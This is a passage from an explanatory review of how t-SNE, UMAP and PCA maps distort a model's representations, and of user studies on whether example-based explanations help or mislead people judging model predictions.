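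Ignoring a constant can even be useful, because random noise spread over very many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE's behaviour may help to filter out this noise. When they sampled data with two real Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the map hardly changed.

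Running PCA before t-SNE makes the cancellation inexact, but Bergam and colleagues could still make datasets with very different separation look alike. Adding a constant to the distances themselves, rather than to their squares, has no effect on UMAP. Its maps of the cell dataset and the impostor looked similar, although some clusters had moved.

### One added point

Bergam and colleagues also sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed both clusters, but after they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters were no longer visible in the t-SNE plot. A PCA plot still showed them.

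This is possible because in high dimensions most points are closer to the centre than to each other. Two points from a round Gaussian cluster with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions are about √4,000 ≈ 63 apart, but each is only about √2,000 ≈ 45 from the cluster's centre. If two such clusters are not too far apart, a point midway between them is therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the 400 points. It attracts dots from both clusters and weakens the attraction between members of the same cluster. It also has hundreds of neighbours that are not neighbours of each other, which a flat page cannot show.

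The effect persisted with 5,000 points. One point affected UMAP less, but several changed the shapes of its clusters considerably. One test used 2,225 BBC news articles, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from a language model. Adding 220 points built from averages of these vectors roughly halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE map for the five topics.

Bergam and colleagues chose these points to cause damage, so the tests don't show how often ordinary data contain such points. But an analyst could add one by accident, for example by including the average vector as a landmark in a map.

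### Far apart, or spread out?

Suppose σ is 1 for some case, and two other clusters lie at distances of 10 and 100 from it. Before normalisation, their similarities to it are exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², and exp(−5,000). Both are effectively zero, so they give t-SNE almost no information about which cluster is further away. The gaps between clusters on the map therefore depend largely on the repulsion between dots and on where the dots started.

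Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from each other in the original data and on t-SNE and UMAP maps. The correlations between the two rankings were at most 0.4, and some were negative. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* notes that several researchers have warned against inferring distances between clusters from such maps. Arora and colleagues proved that even when two Gaussian clusters have the same centre, t-SNE can show the tighter one as a separate group if their spreads differ enough.

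The size of a cluster on the map is also a poor measure of how much its members vary. Suppose a model represents 100 zeros about 1 unit apart and 100 sixes about 10 units apart, in otherwise identical arrangements far from each other. t-SNE gives the sixes a σ ten times as large, which makes their neighbour probabilities the same as those of the zeros, so the map does not reflect the difference in spread. UMAP also adjusts its scale to each case. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists the failure to show differences in density as a known fault of both methods. A viewer who concludes from a compact cluster that the network treats its members almost alike may be quite wrong. PCA would draw the group of sixes ten times as wide as the group of zeros if the map's two directions capture the difference.

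### Outliers

t-SNE cannot show an extreme outlier, whatever the data. Bergam and colleagues measured how far a dot stands out by the widest empty strip that separates it from all the others, divided by the diameter of the rest. They proved that on any finished t-SNE map of a large dataset this ratio is at most about 3.3. In practice it rarely exceeded 0.2.

t-SNE can place an outlier near other dots because the probabilities p(j|i) of a case add up to 1 however remote the case is. The outlier is therefore attracted to other dots about as strongly as any other case is. If its dot moves far away, its similarity to the others on the map falls below the target values, and the attraction pulls it back.

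In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the ordinary ones, while t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP also hid outliers. It tended to place them inside clusters, while t-SNE often left them at the edge. An analyst looking for unusual inputs to a model could easily miss them on a t-SNE or UMAP map.

A developer who adds unfamiliar inputs to an existing map may also see them land in familiar clusters. Chari and Pachter fitted UMAP to cell data and then used the same map to place uniformly distributed random points, which took on a structure much like that of the cells.

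PCA shows an outlier only if it stands out in one of the two directions kept. For example, suppose the two largest variances among 10,000 cases are 50 and 12.5, and one case lies 30 units out in a direction in which the others hardly vary. That case adds only 30²/10,000 = 0.09 to the variance in that direction, so PCA discards the direction and may put the case in the middle of the map. Many outliers together can instead dominate the plot, which then shows the other cases poorly.

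### The elephant

Chari and Pachter concluded that two-dimensional maps are counterproductive for exploring biological data. For their best-known argument, they built a neural network called Picasso that fits cells into any chosen outline, such as an elephant, while preserving the distances between the cells as far as possible. The elephant-shaped maps were about as good as t-SNE and UMAP at preserving the distances between cell types, and better at preserving the spread within each type.

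Lause and colleagues reproduced these results but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. PCA scored best on them, although many cell types overlapped on its maps. When Lause and colleagues tested how well a cell's neighbours on the map predicted its type, PCA and the elephants scored below 62%, while t-SNE and UMAP scored above 90%. t-SNE and UMAP also had silhouette scores more than 0.3 higher.

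The cell types in this reply came from clustering, which could favour methods that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues also simulated a dataset with known classes. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the classes. Chari and Pachter had raised the related problem that common software uses the same graph of neighbours to find clusters and to draw the map, so agreement between the clusters and the map is not independent confirmation.

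The silhouette scores are less convincing than the neighbour test. Lause and colleagues found them much higher on the maps than in the original data, and took this as a sign that distances become less useful in high dimensions. But the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe would also raise the scores. The simulation shows that t-SNE and UMAP can reveal real classes, but a silhouette score computed on the map can't show how separate those classes were in the data.

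The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that the maps distort distances, and neither recommends them for quantitative analysis. Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses, as long as the analyst then tests each one in the original data. This use seems reasonable for maps of a model's representation too, since a suspicious group of dots is easy to check.

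### Checks on a map

The simplest check is to compute the distances in the representation. For a supposed cluster, this means comparing the average distance within it to the average distance to the nearest other cluster, as the silhouette score does. In the four-point example, the values 100.005 and 100.499 show how little separation there is.

For a whole map, two common measures are *trustworthiness*, which penalises false neighbours, and *continuity*, which penalises missing ones:

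Trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σ_{j∈Uᵢ} (r(i, j) − k)

Continuity = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σ_{j∈Vᵢ} (r′(i, j) − k)

Here n is the number of cases and k is the number of neighbours considered, which must be below n/2. Uᵢ contains the cases among the k nearest to i on the map but not in the representation, and r(i, j) is the rank of j among the neighbours of i in the representation. Vᵢ contains the cases among the k nearest to i in the representation but not on the map, and r′(i, j) is the corresponding rank on the map. With five cases and k = 1, the factor in brackets is 1/15. If one case's nearest neighbour on the map is its most distant in the representation, ranked fourth, and the other four cases have the correct nearest neighbour, trustworthiness is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8.

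High values can be misleading. Suppose a map shows 10,000 cases, k is 10, and each case's ten nearest neighbours on the map rank only about 110th in the original data. Trustworthiness is still 0.99, because rank 110 is close compared with 9,999, the farthest possible rank. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, also object that such values mean little for a single map and depend on the choice of k.

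*Precision and recall of neighbours* are stricter measures. Precision is the share of a case's neighbours on the map that are true neighbours, and recall is the share of its true neighbours that are also neighbours on the map. If eight of a case's ten true neighbours are among its 30 nearest dots, recall is 80% and precision is 27%. In the example with only false neighbours, both are 0 for k = 10.

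Van der Hoorn and colleagues also use the terms precision and recall, but for a different test that can be run before the map is drawn. They take the weighted links that t-SNE or UMAP computes before drawing and compare them with labels. If a 6 has 15 links of equal weight and 12 of them lead to other sixes, its precision is 0.8. Its recall is the share of all other sixes that it links to. This test helps to locate a fault. If the links already mix sixes and zeros, no drawing can be expected to separate them. If the links are good but the map is muddled, the fault is in the drawing step. Small neighbourhoods tend to raise precision and lower recall, so an analyst needs both.

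A PCA plot beside the t-SNE map gives an independent view of distances. In the original four-point dataset, two directions keep 99.5% of the variance, and the two pairs are clearly separate. Adding 10,000 lowers that share to 67%, and the pairs no longer form two compact groups, although the t-SNE map is unchanged. A low share is a good reason to check the distances, but it doesn't prove that the clusters are false, because t-SNE can show real clusters that PCA merges.

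None of these checks shows whether the model learnt the clusters. To find out, the analyst can run the same inputs through an untrained copy of the network with random parameters, and map the same layer with the same settings. Hanawa and colleagues used this idea to test rankings of similar cases. Digits may well form clusters in the untrained network too, since t-SNE separates them fairly well from the pixels alone. If neighbours in the representation indicate the right digit 98% of the time in the trained network and 93% of the time in the untrained one, training added only five percentage points.

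## Whether examples improve people's predictions and decisions

Checking a map against the original data takes an analyst. People who use a model in their work are more likely to see a few examples beside its output, because designers often assume that anyone can understand an example. The argument for examples has four steps:

1. People naturally reason from cases.
2. So they find examples easy to grasp.
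3. So people who see examples understand the model better.
4. So they make better decisions with its help.

According to Microsoft's design guidance for AI products, examples help users understand a system's reasoning by "showing rather than telling", and this understanding enables them to predict its behaviour and deal with its mistakes.

Few people dispute the first step, but each later step could fail. Someone can recognise a red, round object and still not know whether its colour or its shape mattered to the model. Understanding the model may not improve decisions either. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the people who could best predict the model's output were no better at correcting its mistakes.

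### Dodge's case against examples

In *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) accepts that reasoning from cases comes very naturally to people, but conjectures that explaining a model by example is a bad idea unless the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something similar. For any other model, he argues, the explanation implies a structure that the model doesn't have, and whoever shows it is "lying to people". Nearest-neighbour classifiers are also uncommon. At most 3.3% of respondents used them in a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions.

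*People seem to dislike case-based explanations.* Binns and colleagues (2018) compared four kinds of written explanation for automated decisions about people. The case-based one for car insurance described a previous customer, Claire, who was 38, had driven for 18 years and had an accident the following year. Participants found case-based explanations less appropriate than explanations that named a change that would have altered the decision, and they also judged the process less fair when it was explained with a case. Dodge and colleagues found something similar in 2019 using explanations generated from a real model that predicted reoffending. One participant objected that the defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended.

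Both studies measured how fair a decision seemed, not whether examples help people spot a wrong one. In the study by Binns and colleagues, the effect appeared mainly when participants compared several formats. The complaint about the 22 individuals may even count in favour of the explanation, because the explanation gave the participant a good reason to question the decision. A third study that Dodge cites, by van der Waa and colleagues, is stronger evidence against examples. Neither examples nor rules improved people's performance over no explanation, and both seemed to persuade people to follow incorrect advice.

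*Distance is a poor measure of whether two cases are comparable.* The same distance in the data may change the decision in one region and make no difference in another. The data also omit relevant facts. Claire's record doesn't mention alcohol or her appetite for risk, so a driver with an almost identical record may drive very differently. Dodge concedes that missing information probably harms every kind of explanation, but he expects it to harm examples most because they depend on distance. The objection is strongest for tables, because viewers of a photograph can see details that the model ignored and may notice that a match is poor.

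*Examples are weak evidence for a strong claim.* They can even contradict the prediction, as when a model labels a case A although only 10% of the cases most similar to it are As. In the 2019 reoffending study, examples contradicted the prediction for 16% of the test data. Dodge compares explanations to evidence in court, and argues that a few examples cannot meet the burden of proof for showing that a system is fit for its purpose. That seems right for an auditor, but someone deciding a single case needs only a reason to look again, which contradictory examples provide.

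*The training data may be unavailable or private.* Even an anonymised case can identify someone through a combination of birth date, gender and location. A designer could use a separate collection of cases that people have agreed to share, as SimplEx allows, but the choice of collection affects what the viewer sees.

Dodge describes case-based reasoning as having four stages: retrieving a case, reusing its solution, revising that solution to fit the new problem and retaining the result. Explanations by example usually stop after reusing the solution. Dodge prefers explanations that change a feature of the query and report the new outcome, and he counts these as case-based reasoning. His criticism therefore applies less to displays that adjust the retrieved cases or present contrasting ones.

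### Which examples people like

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, showed two kinds of example to 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. *Normative* examples are training drawings of the object the user meant to draw, so a user whose cat was not recognised would see other people's cats. *Comparative* examples are drawings of rival objects, which in this case might be dogs and foxes.

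After the system failed, people who saw normative examples felt they understood it better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions of the system, possibly because they exposed its limitations and surprised people.

These results are about users' impressions of the network just after it had made a mistake. A row of well-drawn cats may convince users that their own drawing was at fault, whether or not it was. Users could learn more from the dogs and foxes about what the network confuses with cats, and think less of the network as a result.

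In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to compare explanations of classifiers for images, text, audio and sensor data. The workers preferred examples in every domain except text sentiment classification, where they preferred LIME, a method that marks the words behind a prediction.

Jeyakumar and colleagues' result seems to conflict with what Binns and colleagues found, but the two studies differed in format and question. A picture or a sound clip is easier to compare with the query than a paragraph about Claire. People may well also find that an example explains a decision clearly, yet think it unfair to decide someone's loan by comparing them to a stranger. The result supports the second step of the argument for examples, at least for pictures and sounds, but it is not evidence for the third or fourth.

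### Leaves and rose charts

In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) measured decisions directly. Their participants were 33 staff members at an American national laboratory, 17 of whom had no background in machine learning or data analysis. In each trial, a participant saw a leaf and the species a classifier suggested, then chose whether to follow the suggestion. In each condition, 20 of the 27 suggestions were correct, so following all of them would have produced 74% good decisions. Each participant worked both with and without explanations, and learnt after every decision whether the classifier had been right.

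The explanations showed leaves from the training data. A program linked each leaf to its nearest neighbours in the classifier's representation, then followed the shortest paths from the query leaf through leaves of the suggested species until it reached leaves of other species. Participants therefore saw similar leaves of the suggested species and the closest leaves of other species. The leaves were arranged in a grid with one column per species, a tree or a network. Each leaf appeared as either a greyscale photograph or a *rose chart*, a circular diagram of its measured features.

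All the displays increased the share of good decisions and reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed. Decisions were nearly perfect with photographs. Yang and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. The d was 0.84 for good decisions in one comparison of examples with no explanation, and 1.90 in one comparison of photographs with rose charts.

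These effects are large, but they don't show that people understood the classifier. Yang and colleagues say that participants could not have understood the classification process but could still make good decisions. The photographs probably worked like an illustrated field guide. If the classifier suggests hazel but the leaf looks much more like the photographs of another species, a person can reject the suggestion without knowing anything about the classifier.

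The comparison with rose charts supports this reading. People made worse decisions with the charts than with the photographs, even though the charts showed the features the classifier used and so were closer to its actual reasoning. Yang and colleagues left the feature names off the charts, which may explain some of the difference.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond the laboratory. The study used only ten species, and few people who use a model at work find out within seconds whether it was right.

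### Everyday objects and dog breeds

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared nearest neighbours with heat maps in a study of 320 lay participants. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, which mostly show familiar animals and objects, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. For each photograph, participants saw the label chosen by an image network and the network's confidence, then decided whether the label was correct.

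Every group except the control group also saw one kind of explanation. But before each question, all participants read a short definition of the label and saw three random training images with that label. The experiment therefore tested whether the three *nearest* images help more than three random ones.

| Explanation added to the confidence score | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
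| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation heat map | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people were significantly more accurate with neighbours than with GradCAM or the heat map in the fourth row, which marks only the most eye-catching object. They were also 3.6 points more accurate than the control group, but Nguyen and colleagues did not report that difference as significant. On dog breeds, people shown neighbours were 4.5 points less accurate than the control group, a significant difference.

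The pool of images was unusually difficult. The network had labelled a third of them correctly and another third incorrectly. The rest were *adversarial*, meaning the experimenters had changed the pixels slightly to make the network fail. In a set with these proportions, a person who always answered "no" would score 67%, more than any group scored on dogs.

The choice of neighbours may also have played a part, because the program searched only training images with the label the network had predicted. When the network mistakes one breed for another, the viewer therefore sees the three dogs of the wrong breed that most resemble the query. Yang and colleagues' participants also saw leaves of rival species, which gave them a way to notice when a prediction was wrong.

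### Two similar cases and how they turned out

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people decide to overrule a model. Their 26 participants thought aloud while predicting incomes from tables of personal data and classifying biographies. The experimenters compared feature attribution with examples, which were two similar training cases, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer.

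People given feature scores made no better decisions than people working without the model, and the scores increased over-reliance on it. Examples reduced over-reliance, and people who had them did better than either people alone or the model alone.

Chen and colleagues used the recordings to identify three reasons why participants overruled the model. Some already had a strong opinion about the answer, some thought the explanation gave weight to the wrong features, and some saw signs that the model was unreliable in that case. Examples interfered less with people's own judgement and helped them work out which features mattered. They could also help people notice an error. Suppose a model predicts a high income for someone, and the display shows two similar people who got the same prediction. If one of them actually has a low income, the viewer has a reason to doubt the prediction. Feature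 scores might show only that age and education counted most, which sounds sensible whether or not the prediction is right.

The three examples shown beside the misread 6 were all zeros, which matched the network's wrong answer. Ford and colleagues found that neighbours like these made errors seem more correct. The examples' true labels may therefore matter more than their similarity to the image being classified.

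Chen and colleagues describe their quantitative analysis as exploratory, and their sample of 26 people is small. Nearly three quarters had a graduate degree, and the same share had often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts. Chen and colleagues also cite a contrasting result from an experiment by Wang and Yin, in which feature explanations promoted appropriate reliance more than examples did, though the kind of example and the tasks were different.

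### Houses with adjusted prices, and houses that would cost less

Two studies from 2026 tested examples that go beyond retrieval. In the first, Zhang and colleagues asked 330 people to estimate house prices or salaries using one of four displays. One showed only comparables, and the other three each added a linear formula, linear adjustments or the step-by-step traces. Participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value, and the experimenters took its midpoint as the estimate. For a house worth $520,000, a range of $400,000 to $600,000 would give an estimate of $500,000 and an error of $20,000.

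People shown traces made smaller errors than people shown any other display, and gave narrower ranges. The linear formula and the linear adjustments were no better than unadjusted comparables. Errors fell when the number of comparables increased from one to two, and rose when it increased from three to four.

The gain may not reflect a better understanding of the model. The adjusted prices in the trace display were closer to the real prices, so participants could do better just by copying them. Some people in earlier interviews seem to have done this. One checked only that the linear adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed the final price. Another was convinced by the traces after a few practice cases and felt too lazy to look at the details again. The main study also had no group without comparables, so it can't show whether unadjusted examples helped people.

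In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 crowd workers to a control group with no explanation or to groups that received feature scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals for a model that predicted Dutch house prices. A *point counterfactual* is an artificial case, a single altered version of the house that the model would price €50,000 lower, such as one with a living area of 95 square metres. An *interval counterfactual* is also artificial but gives a range for each feature, such as 90 to 100 square metres.

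The experiment had three parts:

- *Estimating with help.* In 20 trials, participants saw the model's prediction and their explanation, and estimated the true price.
- *Estimating without help.* In another 20, they saw only the house, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction.
- *Choosing who estimates.* In the last 30, they chose whether the model or they themselves should estimate the price.

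In the first part, people with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than the control group (p < 0.05). The improvements with point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and feature scores were not significant. The groups with different explanations did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't establish that intervals work better than points, although Röber and colleagues conclude that interval explanations are superior.

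They also describe the smaller errors as better understanding of the model. But participants estimated the real price while seeing the model's prediction, so this part measured assisted decisions. The second part was much closer to forward simulation, and in it no explanation made people significantly better at predicting the model.

In the third part, people who had seen intervals chose the model more often than the control group did. The difference disappeared when the experimenters hid three of the ten features. Participants tended to make larger errors on their own, so relying on the model was often sensible. But the experiment didn't test whether people chose the model at the right times, which Röber and colleagues note would require varying the model's accuracy.

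Warren and colleagues found some sign that people can learn from counterfactuals. In their experiment, as reported in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), people studied cases about blood alcohol and then made predictions for new ones. Those who had trained with counterfactual explanations were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. The 4.6-point gain over the control group is modest, but it appeared on cases that people had not studied.

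### Why preferences and proxy tasks can mislead

Experimenters often replace the decision they care about with a *proxy task*, an artificial task that is easier to test, such as forward simulation. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) compared proxy tasks with actual decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They found that results on the proxy tasks did not predict how well people decided. Ratings of trust and preference did not predict this either, even when the ratings concerned those same decisions.

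For example, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. One display shows three neighbours that always share the model's answer. People can get a perfect score on the proxy task, predicting the model's output, by copying the neighbours. If the display also leads them to accept every output, 80% of their decisions are right. A second display includes neighbours with the other answer, which makes the output harder to predict, and people get it right only 85% of the time. But if the mixed neighbours lead them to reject half of the model's wrong outputs and none of the right ones, 90% of their decisions are right.

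People may prefer a less helpful display, because one that is pleasant to read can leave out useful information. Most of Yang and colleagues' participants preferred the grid and rated it the easiest to understand. With rose charts, however, they made better decisions using the tree, whose links gave them more information. Röber and colleagues report that in earlier research on point counterfactuals, people consistently rated these explanations as useful and satisfying, but several experiments found no objective improvement in understanding.

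Scores computed without participants have the same weakness. Developers of counterfactual methods often try to change as few features as possible, but Kenny and colleagues point out that the resulting explanations often don't give advice that people can or will follow. For heat maps, Nguyen and colleagues found that common scores, such as whether the brightest point falls on the object, correlated poorly with how well people judged the labels.

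Kenny and colleagues also tried replacing human participants with language models that can process images. They gave 14 such models adapted versions of five human studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The rankings tended to agree, but in the study where participants used explanations to improve a model, agreement was clearly better than chance for only five of the 14 language models. Kenny and colleagues recommend the technique as a supplement to user tests.

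### Task, outcome and control group

The table leaves out studies that measured only impressions or preferences.

| Study | Task | Outcome | Control group or condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Leaves | Following or rejecting suggestions | No explanation | Better |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Everyday objects | Judging labels | Random examples only | No significant gain reported |
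| Nguyen and colleagues | Dog breeds | Judging labels | Random examples only | Worse |
| Chen and colleagues | Incomes and biographies | Decisions and over-reliance | No model | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues | House prices and salaries | Estimating true values | None | Traces better than plain examples |
| Röber and colleagues | House prices | Estimating with the prediction visible | No explanation | Intervals better, points not significantly |
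| Röber and colleagues | House prices | Predicting the model | No explanation | No significant difference |
| Warren and colleagues | Blood alcohol | Predicting new cases after training | Control explanation | Somewhat better |

Image examples helped most when people could compare them with the query by eye and see the alternatives, as with the leaves. Tables of numbers are harder to compare. The displays that worked well for tables all added information to the similar cases, such as their true outcomes, adjusted prices or a range of values.

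The clearest gains were in decisions people made while looking at the examples. There is much less evidence that examples teach people to predict what a model will do. Röber and colleagues tested this and found no significant effect, and participants in Warren and colleagues' study improved only a little. The third step of the argument is therefore the weakest, but the fourth doesn't depend on it, because people can use a labelled leaf to identify another leaf without learning how the classifier works.

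The control groups limit what each result can show. Chen and colleagues compared people who had examples with people who had no model at all, so part of the improvement may come from the model's predictions. Their comparison of examples with feature scores is more informative because both groups saw predictions. Nguyen and colleagues set a harder test by giving their control group random examples. The neighbours they tested might have looked more helpful compared with a group that had only the label, especially for objects whose names people didn't know.

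## When examples mislead people who lack expertise

People may find a model's wrong answer less wrong when they see it beside similar training cases. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) observed this in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, with a network that classifies MNIST digits. In three studies, people judged right and wrong classifications with or without the image's nearest neighbours from the training set. The experimenters selected the neighbours with a variant of COLE, the measure based on feature contributions, and varied the share of wrong classifications from 3% to 60%.

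The neighbours affected only people's judgements of errors. They did not increase trust in the network, which suffered from an error rate of 3% onwards. A year earlier, Ford and colleagues had reported two experiments with matching error rates. These are probably two of the same three studies, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. The average correctness ratings for errors, on a five-point scale, were as follows:

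| Participants | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 165 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| 184 | 1.40 | 1.24 |

The effect is small. A difference of 0.2 is equivalent to one rating in five rising by one point. Everyone could read the digits, and all the averages are well below the midpoint of 3, so people generally still recognised the errors.

### The same task with unfamiliar numerals

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) gave a similar task to people without domain knowledge. They recruited 96 native English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. Each participant judged 21 classifications of MNIST digits and 21 of handwritten numerals from Kannada, a language spoken in the Indian state of Karnataka. Before each set, participants saw the average image of every numeral with its label. They then rated how correct each classification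 was and how helpful its three nearest neighbours were.

The network was about 96% accurate on both collections, but the experimenters gathered errors from several runs, so 9 of the 21 classifications in each set were wrong. They also matched the two sets for how closely the images resembled the average image of their class.

| | MNIST, right | MNIST, wrong | Kannada, right | Kannada, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
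| Participants judged it correctly | almost 100% | 77% | 90% | 43% |
| Mean correctness rating (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 2.15 | 4.26 | 3.15 |
| Mean helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 3.49 | 4.37 | 3.71 |
| Mean time in seconds | 11.5 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 15.4 |

For the first row, Ford and Keane counted ratings of 4 or 5 as accepting a classification and ratings of 1 or 2 as rejecting it. They appear to have left out neutral ratings, because 96 people judging 12 correct classifications each would produce 1,152 ratings, but the reported totals are 1,144 for MNIST and 1,097 for Kannada. If neutral ratings were also left out for errors, people who gave a non-neutral rating to a Kannada error accepted it more often than they rejected it. They rejected only 10% of the correct classifications, so they weren't just guessing.

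People spent as long on the Kannada errors as on the MNIST errors, so they did not miss the Kannada errors because they rushed. They missed most of these errors but still rated the neighbours shown with them as fairly helpful, at 3.71. Trust and satisfaction also did not differ significantly between the two sets of numerals, so a designer who asked only for people's opinions would have missed the problem.

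All 96 participants saw neighbours with every item, so the comparison measures the effect of knowing the numerals, not the effect of examples. Ford and Keane conclude that examples helped people judge correct classifications of unfamiliar numerals but did not help them find errors. Neither conclusion follows without a group that saw no examples. The neighbours would have misled people if such a group had found 60% of the Kannada errors, but helped them if it had found only 30%.

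The dog-breed experiment by Nguyen and colleagues did have a comparison group. Nearest neighbours made lay people less accurate at identifying dog breeds, but not at identifying everyday objects. Although the two sets of photographs differed in more than familiarity, this is better evidence that examples can make people less accurate when they don't know the domain.

Other explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. Dodge cites *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that examples persuade people to follow incorrect advice. The study also found signs of this effect with rule-based explanations of advice for managing diabetes. *HIVE* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two other methods, and found that they encouraged people to trust even incorrect predictions and did not help them enough to tell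 these from correct ones.

### A plausible match

A faithful example can lead to a false belief in several ways. The simplest is that a close match makes an error look reasonable. When the network misreads a 6 as a 0, it has represented the 6 much like certain zeros. A search of the representation returns those same zeros, so the evidence the viewer sees is based on the same resemblance that contributed to the error.

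The studies by Kenny and colleagues are good evidence for this mechanism because they compared people who saw neighbours with people who didn't. Participants could read digits, so not knowing what a 6 looks like can't explain why they rated the errors as more correct. Finding a mistake understandable is harmless and may even help a developer, but it becomes a problem when the viewer also becomes less sure that it is a mistake. The higher correctness ratings suggest that this happened.

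### Where one numeral ends and another begins

People who read Arabic numerals know that a handwritten 2 with a loop at the bottom is not an 8, because its upper part is open. Ford and Keane contrast this with *mūru*, the Kannada numeral for 3. They show its printed form beside three handwritten symbols, the last of which is a different numeral. Someone who doesn't know the script can compare each symbol with the printed form but can't tell how much a handwritten *mūru* may differ from it.

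Neighbours can make this worse. Suppose two classes differ in one measurement. Class A runs from 0 to 6 with an average of 3, and class B runs from 6 to 10 with an average of 8. The model wrongly puts a query at 6.4 in class A. A viewer who knows only the averages would reject this answer, because 6.4 is closer to the average of B (1.6 away) than to the average of A (3.4 away). The display then shows three cases from class A, at 5.7, 5.8 and 5.9. The viewer learns that class A extends almost as far as the query, and may accept the wrong answer.

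The low score on Kannada errors fits this account, although the experiment did not separate it from other effects of unfamiliarity. Ford and Keane suggest that examples might help novices understand variation within a class but not the differences between classes. They also cite a 2017 study by Searston and Tangen, in which fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices at finding matches and outliers among fingerprints but no better with upside-down faces. This skill seems to depend on experience with a particular kind of image.

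### Reading more into a case than it shows

Three zeros shown beside a misread 6 are evidence about that one image, but a viewer may conclude that the network confuses all sixes with zeros, or that it always relies on stroke thickness. Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this kind of overgeneralisation with 200 people in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They used four types of explanation: a description of the model, a picture of its decision surface, counterfactuals and feature importance. Both models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, were transparent, so any false beliefs came from how people read the explanations rather than from unfaithful explanations.

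For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left open, and they did better on the first. Feature importance and the decision surface were the easiest to understand, but people drew more unsupported conclusions from them than from counterfactuals and model descriptions, which were harder to understand. Participants who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the limits of the explanation. An explanation that is easy to read may therefore give people less reason to ask what is missing.

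In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied the reasoning behind such mistakes by interviewing nine people without formal training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. The participants were shown a counterfactual, which gives the smallest changes that would raise an applicant's score to a target. All nine understood which features the applicant would have to change, but seven also assumed that those features had mattered most to the original score.

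*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, but the smallest change that lowers the risk involves blood pressure and exercise. A patient who saw only that change, known as a counterfactual, might wrongly conclude that cholesterol hardly mattered.

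Neither experiment tested neighbours or prototypes. Xuan and colleagues note that neighbours show the closest training cases but not the model's general behaviour, and that prototypes with criticisms don't show how well the model generalises. Designers can use these limits to decide which misreadings to look for, but the limits aren't evidence of how often people make them.

### Three supporting cases out of thirty

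The person who builds the display can also select cases that favour the model. In Dodge's example, only 10% of the most similar cases share the predicted label A, so the 30 nearest cases would include three As, exactly enough to fill a typical display. A designer who searches only for As would always find all three, while a program that drew three of the 30 cases at random would have a 1 in 4,060 chance of doing so.

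This needn't be deliberate. In the dog-breed experiment, the search rule guaranteed that every neighbour supported the prediction. No group saw neighbours from an unrestricted search, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm this rule did. The choice of corpus in SimplEx can have a similar effect, as with the misclassified British patient.

A simple precaution is to state the rule used to search for examples and give a count, such as "3 of the 30 nearest cases have this label". Viewers can understand the count without knowing the domain. However, the count would also be misleading if the distance measure were poor, and experimenters would still have to test whether people pay attention to it.

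### Remedies and their tests

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from rival classes | Plausible matches, unclear class limits | Better decisions about leaves |
| Information about the domain | Unclear class limits | Fewer risky investments |
| Examples chosen for the viewer | Gaps in what the viewer can distinguish | Better than other examples in one of two tasks |
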